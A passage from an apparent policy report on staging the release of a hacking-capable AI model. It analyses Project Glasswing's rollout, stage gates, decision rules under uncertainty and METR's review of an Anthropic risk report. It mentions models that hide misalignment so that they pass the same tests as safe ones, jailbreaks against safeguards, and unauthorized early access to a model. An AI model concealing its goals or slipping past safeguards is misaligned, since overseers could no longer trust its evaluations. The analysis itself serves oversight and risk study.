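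This explains the earlier finding that defenders gain little when everyone gets a better model. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' losses fall only from 13.8 to 13.2 units. With two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview is to reserve it for defenders for 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and reduces defenders' losses by 3.5 units. Subtracting the delay penalty of 0.05 units per week, or 1.2 units in total, leaves a net gain of about 2.3 units.

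The researchers then drew the chances of success at random from the range of the panel's estimates, 150 times for each step from one model to the next. Some limited release was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. The highest figure was for the step to Mythos Preview, because its largest gains were in attack. These draws used one flaw instead of two, and the median window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks. Going from one flaw to two therefore doubles the recommended wait, although real defenders face thousands of flaws.

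### How far to trust the 168 days

The delay cost of 0.05 units is an assumption. The researchers chose it because, in a trial version of the game, it fell in the range where the best window is longer than zero but shorter than the maximum. In an earlier estimate, withholding a model that is 10 percent more useful than its best rival cost users $9 billion over six months, or about $350 million a week. For that to equal 0.05 units, a single unpatched flaw would have to cause $7 billion of damage a week. If the flaw caused $1 billion a week, the delay cost would be 0.35 units and the best window would be shorter. Some head start remained worthwhile across the delay costs that the researchers tried, but the best number of weeks changed.

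The game also assumes that attackers can't get the model early. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a small group that gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that the group still had access. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for hacking, but a criminal group might have. If attackers had a 2 percent chance of getting a model each week, they would have a 38 percent chance of getting it within a 24-week window.

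The game has only one laboratory, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival's release would also end the head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many others to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A 168-day window is slightly shorter than the low end of that range.

The game includes only harm from hacking. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could also significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical or biological weapons. Giving programmers a few months' head start does not reduce that risk.

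Finally, every patch in the game works. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models try to repair six complex, high-impact flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour, and they often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take. If defenders need skilled people to check each patch, a better model speeds them up less than the panel assumed.

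### Project Glasswing in practice

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the closest real case of staged access. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, for cybersecurity work only. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic restricted access largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

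The best result came from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Mozilla could repair its own code, whereas much open-source software depends on volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

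Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. A week later, nine weeks after the start, it ended the limited phase by releasing two versions of a new model, an option the game doesn't include. The public got Fable 5, which passes requests about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8, while vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. In one set of hacking tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. As long as they work, the public has most of the new model's benefits and defenders keep their lead. At the time, GPT-5.5, the strongest rival available to the public, was still well behind Mythos Preview in hacking tests.

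The government's order interrupted both releases. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and Bove (2026) reported on July 1 that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. In October, Anthropic reorganised its programmes for defenders into three levels of access.

Open-source projects continued to patch flaws more slowly than Anthropic reported them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all kinds and the projects had patched 97. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number waiting for a patch tripled to almost 4,500.

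VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, not 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the gap to definitions, since 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger and 629 includes every patch the company knows of. It also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products. VulnCheck's complaint that maintainers are overloaded has better support. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw.

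VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The flaws may have been less dangerous than Anthropic had suggested, or defenders may have fixed them first. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether Glasswing made attacks less frequent, as the game predicts.

### When another week is worth the wait

A stage should continue as long as another week of repairs and evidence is worth more than the delay costs, which is the same rule used to time a launch. In an invented example, the flaws that a new model could exploit would cause $8 billion of damage if everyone got the model today. Delay costs $200 million a week, and each week defenders cut the remaining potential damage by 5 percent. The first week therefore saves $400 million. After 14 weeks, just over half the potential damage is gone and another week would save less than $200 million,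 so the stage should end then.

If defenders remove only 3 percent a week, the best length drops to six weeks. At 2 percent, even the first week saves only $160 million, so waiting isn't worthwhile on these grounds. Slow repairs are a reason to pay for more reviewers and programmers, but may not be a reason to wait longer. A risk of leaks or a rival release also makes the later weeks worth less.

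### Rules for moving between stages

A stage gate is a decision point between one level of access and the next, where the tests are fixed in advance. Anthropic made general release of models like Mythos conditional on "far stronger safeguards", but did not say how their strength would be measured. The gates below are for a model that is good at hacking, and the figures are invented.

| Expansion | What the developer measures | Result that stops it | Who decides |
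|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 organisations to 500 | Harmful actions that users had not authorised, over 30,000 sessions; unexplained accounts | One of either | Head of security |
| From 500 to 5,000 | Share of reported serious flaws with a patch that most users have installed | Below 60 percent, or a backlog that has grown for four weeks | Safety committee, with outside software maintainers |
| General hosted access | 2,000 hours of attacks on the safeguards by outside testers | A universal jailbreak, or a narrow one that gives more help than public models do | Board, after a regulator has seen the evidence |

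The figure of 30,000 sessions comes from the earlier formula. If none of them contains a harmful action, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one does, the developer would need about 47,000 sessions in total to reach the same confidence. Smaller expansions limit the harm from a rate that was too low to detect. If a stage has no harmful actions and the next has ten times as many sessions, a rate that the first stage could have missed would cause at most about 30 harmful actions in the next. With a thousand times as many sessions, it could cause about 3,000.

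The second gate counts installed patches because finding a flaw doesn't protect users until it is fixed. The number of flaws found is also easy to inflate, as the reports to curl suggest. A developer that can't speed up the repairs should weigh the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks, as above, and openly change the 60 percent threshold if the drawbacks are greater.

The third gate separates kinds of jailbreak because Anthropic says that no developer can currently prevent them all, so a rule that any jailbreak stops a release would block every frontier model. If only universal jailbreaks counted, a narrow one that helped with a single devastating attack would not stop a release. Comparing the help a jailbreak gives with what public models already offer avoids both problems.

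One named person on duty should be able to suspend access within the hour, but restoring or widening it should require the full procedure. If the evidence is late or incomplete, access should stay at its current level. Before each stage begins, the developer should publish the tests or file them with a regulator, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

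## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be estimated

A developer can use a stage gate to decide when to stop, but still has to choose where to start. In the worked example, that choice depends on *p*, the added probability of catastrophe from general release, and it may be impossible to tell whether *p* is closer to 0.01 percent or 1 percent. Calculating expected value requires a single figure for *p*, while several other decision rules require only a range or a set of plausible probabilities. The economist Charles Manski argues in *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) that researchers have generally assumed planners know enough to find the best action, although the consequences of actions are often highly uncertain.

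### Sorting the inputs

Some inputs are much better known than others, so the analyst should sort them before giving up on numbers.

| Input | Status in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help that the model gives with a defined task | Measurable | Testers can compare people with and without the model |
| Failures of safeguards against known attacks | Measurable | Testers can repeat the attacks and count |
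| Known misbehaviour in tests | Measurable | Transcripts record each case |
| Value of all AI tools to their users | Measurable | Surveys can offer people money to give the tools up |
| Value per death | Range | People's choices about small risks give different figures |
| Loss from a specified attack | Range | Past disasters and insurers' models cover similar damage |
| Time until rivals match the model | Range | Past lags are on record but may not continue |
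| Benefit that one model adds | Range | Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ about twentyfold |
| Attempts at cybercrime | Range | Companies detect many cases and miss others |
| Attempts at mass killing | Not estimable | There are too few cases to give a rate |
| Severe misalignment that a model hides | Not estimable | A safe model and a dangerous one that hides well pass the same tests |
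| Rivals' reaction to a release | Not estimable | Nobody sees what rivals would have done otherwise |
| Dangers that nobody has listed | Not estimable | There is no described event to give a probability to |

The table omits the list of attributes and the weight given to future people because they are value judgements, which no evidence can settle. The discount rate is partly a value judgement too.

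The probability of catastrophe is a product of several of these inputs, so an estimate of it is only as good as the worst estimate among them. Barrett and colleagues, writing about what decision-makers need to understand, note that the support for a safety argument changes as uncertainty grows. The argument can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on theory when uncertainty is very high. For example, an expert can give reasons why a model probably couldn't hide its goals, even though they can't count how often models do.

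### A wide range and no defensible range

A wide range is defensible if someone can give a reason for each end. An insurer might put the loss from an attack on a power grid between $50 billion and $1 trillion because the low figure matches a long regional blackout and the high figure a national one. New evidence could move either end. If an expert puts *p* below 1 percent and can't say why it isn't 10 percent, the upper end of the range is unjustified, even if the analyst recorded it carefully.

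In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes that no one has imagined, a harder case known as radical uncertainty. They point out that probability theory presupposes events that someone can describe and tell apart, so a probability range for "all the dangers we haven't thought of" would apply to something undefined.

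Most rules for choosing "without probabilities" still need a range for *p*. The range of 0.01 to 1 percent in the next examples is an assumption, and moving its upper end can change the choice.

### Three rules applied to the worked example

The table gives the net value of each option at the two ends of the range, in billions of dollars. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option for the same *p*.

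| Option | Value if *p* is 0.01% | Value if *p* is 1% | Regret if *p* is 0.01% | Regret if *p* is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Vetted access first | 13.7 | −16 | 8.3 | 16 | 16 |
| General release now | 19 | −80 | 3 | 80 | 80 |
| Open weights | 22 | −275 | 0 | 275 | 275 |

**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst result is best. The worst results are 0, −16, −80 and −275, so the maximin choice is withholding. Only the worst results count, so the choice would be the same even if vetted access were worth $1,000 billion in the good case and still lost $16 billion in the bad one.

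**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between the value of the best option and the value of the one chosen. If *p* turns out to be 0.01 percent, open weights would have been best, at $22 billion, so withholding the model has a regret of 22 − 0 = $22 billion. If *p* is 1 percent, withholding would have been best, so vetted access has a regret of 0 − (−16) = $16 billion. That is the smallest figure in the last column, so vetted access is the minimax regret choice. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because each option's value changes linearly with *p*, so its regret is greatest at one end or the other.

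With the lower end of the range fixed at 0.01 percent, minimax regret selects open weights if the upper end of the range is below 0.04 percent, general release from 0.04 to about 0.2 percent, vetted access from there up to 1.2 percent, and withholding above that.

Minimax regret can also change its recommendation when an option the developer would never have chosen is removed. Suppose the upper end is 1.15 percent. The largest regret is $20.5 billion for vetted access and $22 billion for withholding, so the rule selects vetted access. If the developer removes open weights, which it was never going to choose, the best result at 0.01 percent becomes the $19 billion from general release. The largest regret for withholding then falls to $19 billion, and the rule selects withholding instead. Anyone who uses this rule should therefore check that every option on the list is a real one.

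**Hurwicz's rule**, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, mixes the worst and best results. If α is the weight on the worst, the scores are:

- withhold: 0;
- vetted access: −16α + 13.7(1 − α) = 13.7 − 29.7α;
- general release: −80α + 19(1 − α) = 19 − 99α;
- open weights: −275α + 22(1 − α) = 22 − 297α.

Vetted access ranks first when α, the weight given to the worst case, is between 5.3/69.3 (about 0.08) and 13.7/29.7 (about 0.46). Below that range general release beats it, and above that range withholding does. Open weights rank first only if α is below about 0.015.

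The rule does not determine α. Choosing α in this example amounts to choosing a value of *p*, because the payoffs are linear in *p*. Giving 46 percent of the weight to a *p* of 1 percent and the rest to a *p* of 0.01 percent produces an average of 0.47 percent, which is the break-even point between vetted access and withholding.

### Using several probabilities at once

Experts often know more than the two ends of a range. In the staged access example, *p* had a 10 percent chance of being 1 percent and a 90 percent chance of being 0.01 percent. Suppose the experts can agree only that the chance of the higher figure is between 5 and 30 percent.

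Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, from 1989, deals with this in three steps:

1. Collect every set of probabilities that the experts consider plausible.
2. Calculate the expected value of each option under each set, and keep the lowest.
3. Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

| Option | Expected value at a 5% chance | Expected value at a 30% chance | Lowest |
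|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted access first | 12.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| General release now | 14.1 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Open weights | 7.2 | −67.1 | −67.1 |

The rule picks vetted access. It would pick withholding only if the experts thought the chance of the higher figure might exceed 46 percent. Maximin is the extreme version of the rule, in which one plausible view is that the worst case is certain.

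Smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, lets every view count instead of only the gloomiest:

1. Give each possible value of *p* a rough weight.
2. Calculate each option's value at each *p*.
3. Pass those values through a curve that makes losses count for more than equal gains, then average them.

One convenient curve gives an option the score

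−λ × log(average of e^(−x/λ))

where *x* is its value at a given *p*, and a smaller λ means more caution. With weights of 90 and 10 percent and a λ of $50 billion, the average for vetted access is 0.9 × e^(−13.7/50) + 0.1 × e^(16/50) = 0.822, and its score is −50 × log 0.822 = $9.8 billion. General release scores −$5.3 billion. Their plain expected values were $10.7 billion and $9.1 billion, so this much caution hardly affects vetted access but rules out general release. Withholding comes first only if λ is below about $7.5 billion.

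*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) derives the same formula by starting from the concern that a planner's probabilities are wrong. The planner imagines an adversary who alters the probabilities after seeing the chosen policy, but is penalized for moving them far from the planner's own belief. This makes the planner more pessimistic about options that could lead to larger losses. With the figures above, the adversary would raise the chance of the bad case from 10 percent to 17 percent under vetted access, 45 percent under general release and 98 percent under open weights.

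An experiment that Mudekereza cites can help in choosing λ. On average, people would give up 8.4 percent of their expected payoff to avoid unknown probabilities, and another 5.3 percent to avoid the chance that every available model is wrong. A λ of $50 billion lowers the value of vetted access by about 9 percent, which is close to the 8.4 percent for unknown probabilities. But people's choices about small sums in a laboratory are weak evidence of how a government should treat a million deaths.

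*Robust Social Planning* opens with experts' disagreement about AI, including Jones's work on extinction, but it doesn't solve Jones's model. Its main applications are to treatment choice, asset pricing and macroeconomics. One of its main results is that a planner who wants this kind of protection, and has to combine several people's beliefs, adopts one person's belief rather than any blend. The planner chooses the belief under which welfare is highest, which in a release decision could be the optimist's. Blending becomes possible if people want different things and some of their beliefs overlap.

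Climate economists have used these rules for longer. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), one study found that cutting emissions is worth more to people who dislike unknown probabilities, and another found that policymakers generally dislike them. These findings may not carry over to AI, because the cautious option is usually clear in climate policy, whereas withholding a model has unknown consequences of its own.

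### Looking for options that hold up

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, uses a computer to find out where an option fails:

1. Pick a promising option.
2. Calculate its result in thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of inputs.
3. Find what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. Change the option to deal with those futures, and repeat.

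Vetted access loses money when *p* multiplied by the share of risk that remains after vetting is above 0.14 percent, so it fails when *p* is high and vetting leaves too much of the risk in place. The developer might therefore plan to end the programme after three months if warning signs appear. If the signs always appear when *p* is 1 percent and never when it is 0.01 percent, the worst result improves from −$16 billion to −$4 billion and the largest regret falls from $16 billion to $8.3 billion. This is a bigger gain than any change of decision rule would bring, but it depends on the warning signs appearing before the harm occurs.

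The method can also support a conclusion without a trusted probability. Jones found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios and combinations of inputs considered, even if future generations are given no weight. The best amount to spend varied far more across these cases than the conclusion that at least 1 percent is justified. But "most" refers to the cases the analyst chose to run, so adding a thousand harmless futures would change the percentage even though the actual risk stayed the same.

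Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim devised, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it can be:

1. State the best estimate of *p*.
2. State the lowest result that the decision-maker would accept.
3. For each option, find how far *p* can rise before the result falls below that minimum.
4. Choose the option that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the best estimate of *p* is 0.05 percent and the developer wants at least $5 billion. Vetted access meets this target up to a *p* of 0.3 percent, where 14 − 3,000*p* = 5. That is six times the estimate. General release meets it up to 0.15 percent, open weights up to 0.067 percent, and withholding never meets it, so the rule picks vetted access. If the developer only wants to avoid a loss, withholding is safe at any *p* and ranks first. If it wants at least $12 billion, general release tolerates the largest error in the estimate.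 A company under pressure to earn more would therefore choose a riskier option as its "robust" one.

A more basic problem is that info-gap analysis starts its search at the best estimate. If the estimate of *p* is 0.05 percent but the true value is 3 percent, it doesn't help to know that an option tolerates six times the estimate, or 0.3 percent. The method suits rough estimates that people have some reason to trust, and they have no such estimate for hidden misalignment.

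Caution also worsens results when the estimated probabilities are good. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) used simulations to compare an ordinary rule, which treats the estimates as correct, with two robust rules. One guarded against moderate errors (0.5 on the study's scale) and the other against extreme errors (0.95). The ordinary rule did best until the actual error passed about 0.2, when the milder robust rule overtook it. The stricter rule overtook the ordinary rule only at about 0.5.

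### When a worst-case rule is justified

Maximin looks absurd for everyday choices, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that it is reasonable when four conditions hold together:

- decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
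- the other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept;
- the threats they consider are realistic.

Estimates of the probability of hidden misalignment are unreliable for a model much more capable than any before it. This is doubtful for a small improvement on a model that millions of people already use, because the earlier model's record is some evidence about the new one.

*Little interest in further gains.* Someone who already has a good chatbot may not care much about a slightly better one, but a patient waiting for a treatment does care about further gains, and so does a hospital with unrepaired software. Similarly, in Jones's models, extra wealth soon loses its value but extra years of life don't. The condition therefore fits an AI model whose main benefit is convenience much better than one that would speed up medicine.

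*Unacceptable outcomes.* A million deaths would clearly be unacceptable, and so would extinction. But this condition is useful only if the cautious option avoids such outcomes, and withholding the model may not avoid them.

The threats considered must be realistic, because otherwise any invented disaster could block any action. But calling a threat realistic is itself a rough judgement of probability. Trials and past attempts can support that judgement for a biological attack, but nothing can support it for dangers that nobody has listed.

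A serious objection is that withholding has its own worst case, which the payoff table omits by defining the value of withholding as zero. Suppose that if the developer withholds, a careless rival might take its customers and raise the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion, the worst result of withholding is −$20 billion. If vetted access would keep those customers, the worst result of vetted access is still −$16 billion, so it becomes the maximin choice. Any such scenario in which withholding loses more than $16 billion changes the choice in the same way, however unlikely the scenario is.

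Applying maximin to final outcomes instead of to *p* leads to choosing open weights, which is an even stranger answer. Some probability of catastrophe remains under every option, so the worst outcome is the same million deaths for each. The options then differ only in their benefits, and open weights have the largest. A worst-case rule works only if the cautious option eliminates the worst case.

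*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. If that describes the industry, one company's restraint is unlikely to stop the others. The results also suggest that governments could improve welfare in some circumstances by binding companies to their promises or by cautiously entering the race themselves.

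Gardiner's conditions therefore support a worst-case rule mainly for a regulator, or a group of governments, that can bind every developer. A single company has a good case for the rule when an action creates a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist, such as letting a poorly understood model train its successor, but a weak case when rivals already offer the same dangerous help.

### Fixed thresholds

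Most developers avoid these calculations by relying on capability thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare these with risk thresholds, which state how likely a given harm may be. They recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Map the paths from a model's abilities to the harm.
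3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, and rely mainly on it in decisions.

A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to look at its risk estimate and then decide that this much risk is acceptable. It also forces someone to act on the estimate. If the limits for hacking and biological weapons use the same unit, such as expected deaths, the company can divide its safety budget sensibly between them. Testing a model for an ability is also much easier than estimating *p*.

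A risk threshold does not account for a release's benefit. Suppose a regulator forbids any release that adds more than 0.05 percentage points to the probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe. At that limit the added expected loss is 0.0005 × 10,000 = $5 billion, so the limit is set correctly only for a release whose benefit is $5 billion. Vetted access in the worked example is worth $14 billion before subtracting the risk. At a *p* of 0.3 percent it adds 0.09 points, so the limit forbids it even though its net value is 14 − 9 = $5 billion.

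Borrowing a limit from another industry makes the comparison even harder to see. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N². For a million deaths, N is 100,000 and the limit is 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion. No developer could show that a frontier model meets this limit. Koessler and colleagues report that, across industries, the accepted yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

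The scope of a risk limit matters as much as its level. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three dangers in a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. This hardly changed the total risk allowed, but if an AI developer could divide one danger into ten and meet the same limit for each, it could accept ten times the risk.

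A strict limit also creates an incentive to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate the probability of each step of an attack, so that nobody can adjust the estimates to bring their product under the limit. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions. A company that crosses one might have to tell its board or a regulator, or bring in outside testers.

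British nuclear regulators use two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than their benefits are worth. Operators therefore still have to compare costs and benefits in the middle range, where most of the hard cases are.

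Some safety rules need no probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues give one example, the goal that no single failure should cause loss of life. A developer could apply this by requiring two independent safeguards. This protects against mistakes in the estimates, but it gives no way to tell when two safeguards are enough.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold with little or no evidence. They reply that a developer's choice implies a probability even if the developer never states one. A developer that prefers vetted access to both withholding and general release is acting as if *p* were between 0.086 and 0.47 percent, and one that withholds is acting as if *p* were higher. Bayesians think it is better to state the figure so that other people can dispute it.

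The standard argument for using probabilities anyway comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with definite probabilities. Worst-case rules such as maximin can break those conditions. Suppose a developer following maximin refuses to release a model because *p*, the probability of catastrophe, might be high. It then considers spending $1 billion on a safeguard that may or may not work. In the worst case the safeguard does nothing and the money is gone, so the developer rejects it too, even though it might prevent the catastrophe.

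Opponents answer with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they expect more than 30 black balls. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices, yet many people stand by them after someone explains the conflict. Bayesians consider this a mistake, but others think it is reasonable to prefer known odds.

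A more practical difficulty is that an analyst can represent the same ignorance with different probabilities, which can lead to different decisions. Suppose the analyst knows only that *p* lies between 0.01 and 1 percent. One natural assumption is that every value in the range is equally likely. The average is then 0.505 percent, and withholding is best. Another natural assumption is that every value of the logarithm of *p* is equally likely, so *p* is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 percent as between 0.1 and 1 percent. The average is then 0.215 percent, and vetted access is best, at about $7.5 billion.

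The Bayesians are right that every choice commits the developer to some claim about *p*, and an analyst should always report that claim. As in break-even analysis, this can reveal that even the choice's supporters don't believe the claim. But the claim is inferred from the choice, so it isn't evidence that the choice was right.

### Matching the rule to the situation

| Situation | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
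|---|---|---|
| Reasonable data, moderate losses, many similar decisions | Expected value | Small errors in *p* matter if the loss is huge |
| A defensible range for *p*, and access that the developer can withdraw | Minimax regret | Depends on the upper end and on the list of options |
| Several plausible sets of probabilities and no agreed weights | Maxmin expected utility | One extreme view can decide the matter |
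| Several plausible values of *p* with rough weights | Smooth ambiguity aversion | Nobody knows the right degree of caution |
| Options that the developer can still redesign | Robust decision making | Depends on which futures the analyst includes |
| A trusted rough estimate and a minimum result | Info-gap analysis | No protection if the estimate is far out |
| No defensible range, an irreversible step, a realistic threat of extinction, and power to bind rivals | Maximin | Ignores all benefits |
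| Routine decisions by staff under pressure to release | A threshold set in advance | Hides the benefit, and rewards low estimates |

Hurwicz's rule is omitted because the weight it gives the worst outcome relative to the best has no basis apart from the decision-maker's temperament. The rule is still useful for showing how pessimistic someone would have to be to prefer one option to another.

Most of these rules favour vetted access in the worked example, but they may not agree when the figures change. If the upper end were 2 percent, minimax regret would favour withholding, as maximin already does. A developer that runs every rule and then reports the one it likes might as well have chosen its own value of *p*, so it should name the rule and give its reasons before anyone calculates the results.

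## Checking a finished analysis

A board member, regulator or journalist usually sees an analysis only after the developer has chosen the options, the numbers and the decision rule. They can rarely redo the work, but they can check whether the conclusion follows from what the developer wrote down. Anthropic's risk reports are good test cases because the company has twice published a conclusion about whether the benefits of its work justify the risks.

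### What Anthropic promises and publishes

In one sentence, Anthropic's scaling policy requires each risk report to explain whether the company believes that the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and if so why. Apart from the extra duties that apply when the company makes a marginal argument, the policy doesn't require numbers, alternatives or a decision rule.

The reports come out every three to six months and cover Anthropic's models together. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but only of that model's risks. The policy therefore never requires Anthropic to weigh the benefits of a single release against its risks.

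In section 6.2 of its February 2026 report, Anthropic described three kinds of benefit it can provide by staying at the frontier: putting extra effort into uses such as medicine and education, making safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and informing policymakers and the public. It gave examples of each but didn't estimate their value. It counted only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which is a sensible limit, though the list leaves out most of what ordinary users gain from a better model.

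Section 6.3 gives the overall balance in two sentences. Anthropic considered the risks low for each threat and concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society. It added the caveat that its models may help rivals build dangerous systems sooner, because rivals can train on their outputs, learn from leaks and attract investment that Anthropic's success encourages. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it may also keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Anthropic wrote that it isn't obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers risk overall. If the sign of such a large effect is unknown, the cost-benefit conclusion can only be a judgement.

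Section 5.3 is the counterpart in the August report. According to thezvi, the newer examples include the delay of Mythos Preview's general release, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and support for state safety laws. Anthropic again concluded that its development passes a cost-benefit test. "They would think that," thezvi writes, and adds that the company can't be objective about it.

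The table compares the two reports with the six inputs that a decision model needs.

| Input | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Threats and kinds of benefit, in words | The same, with newer examples |
| Value of outcomes on a common scale | Left out | A dollar comparison for pandemics; no value for the benefits |
| Conditional catastrophe probability | Overall ratings in words, not separated by option | Ratings in words; numerical ranges for one threat |
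| Marginal contribution | In words; the effect of acceleration left open | In words; the effect of acceleration left open |
| Forgone benefit | A list with no amounts | A list with no amounts |
| Weight of later years | Left out | Left out |

According to thezvi, Anthropic gives each capable group a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to develop a new kind of biological weapon, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are ten such groups.

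Anthropic also writes that a 1 percent yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that such a pandemic would cost $20 trillion or more. It expects the worst new weapons to do at least ten times as much damage. If the damage were $200 trillion, the expected loss from this threat would be between $1 billion and $400 billion a year. If Anthropic's models accounted for a tenth of that, they would add between $100 million and $40 billion a year. Anthropic did not put any value on the benefits, so a reader cannot compare them with this loss.

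### METR's review of the February report

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low," mainly on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far from able to replace its researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so the case depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasons in detail:

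- **The answers were too coarse.** The key question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest extra tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40 percent would have produced the same result as fifteen who thought it was 1 percent.
- **The survey may have encouraged low answers.** Its opening line told staff that it was a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out. A heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see." Anthropic also sent follow-up messages only to the five people whose first answers implied more risk.
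- **The report misstated the result.** It said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.
- **Full automation was the wrong test.** If AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without crossing the line.
- **One field stood in for all the others.** Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for weapons research and other fields, but didn't argue that automation would come to AI research first.

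METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So the rating may well have been right, but readers of the report had no good way to know that.

Anthropic said the employees who gave the five answers had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey and dropped that criticism from an updated version of its review. Anthropic's policy also now counts a doubling in the speed of AI progress as crossing the threshold, which partly answers the objection about full automation.

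Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under the same condition when they reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Slowness is another weakness. METR published its review of the February report on May 8, a month after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review didn't cover.

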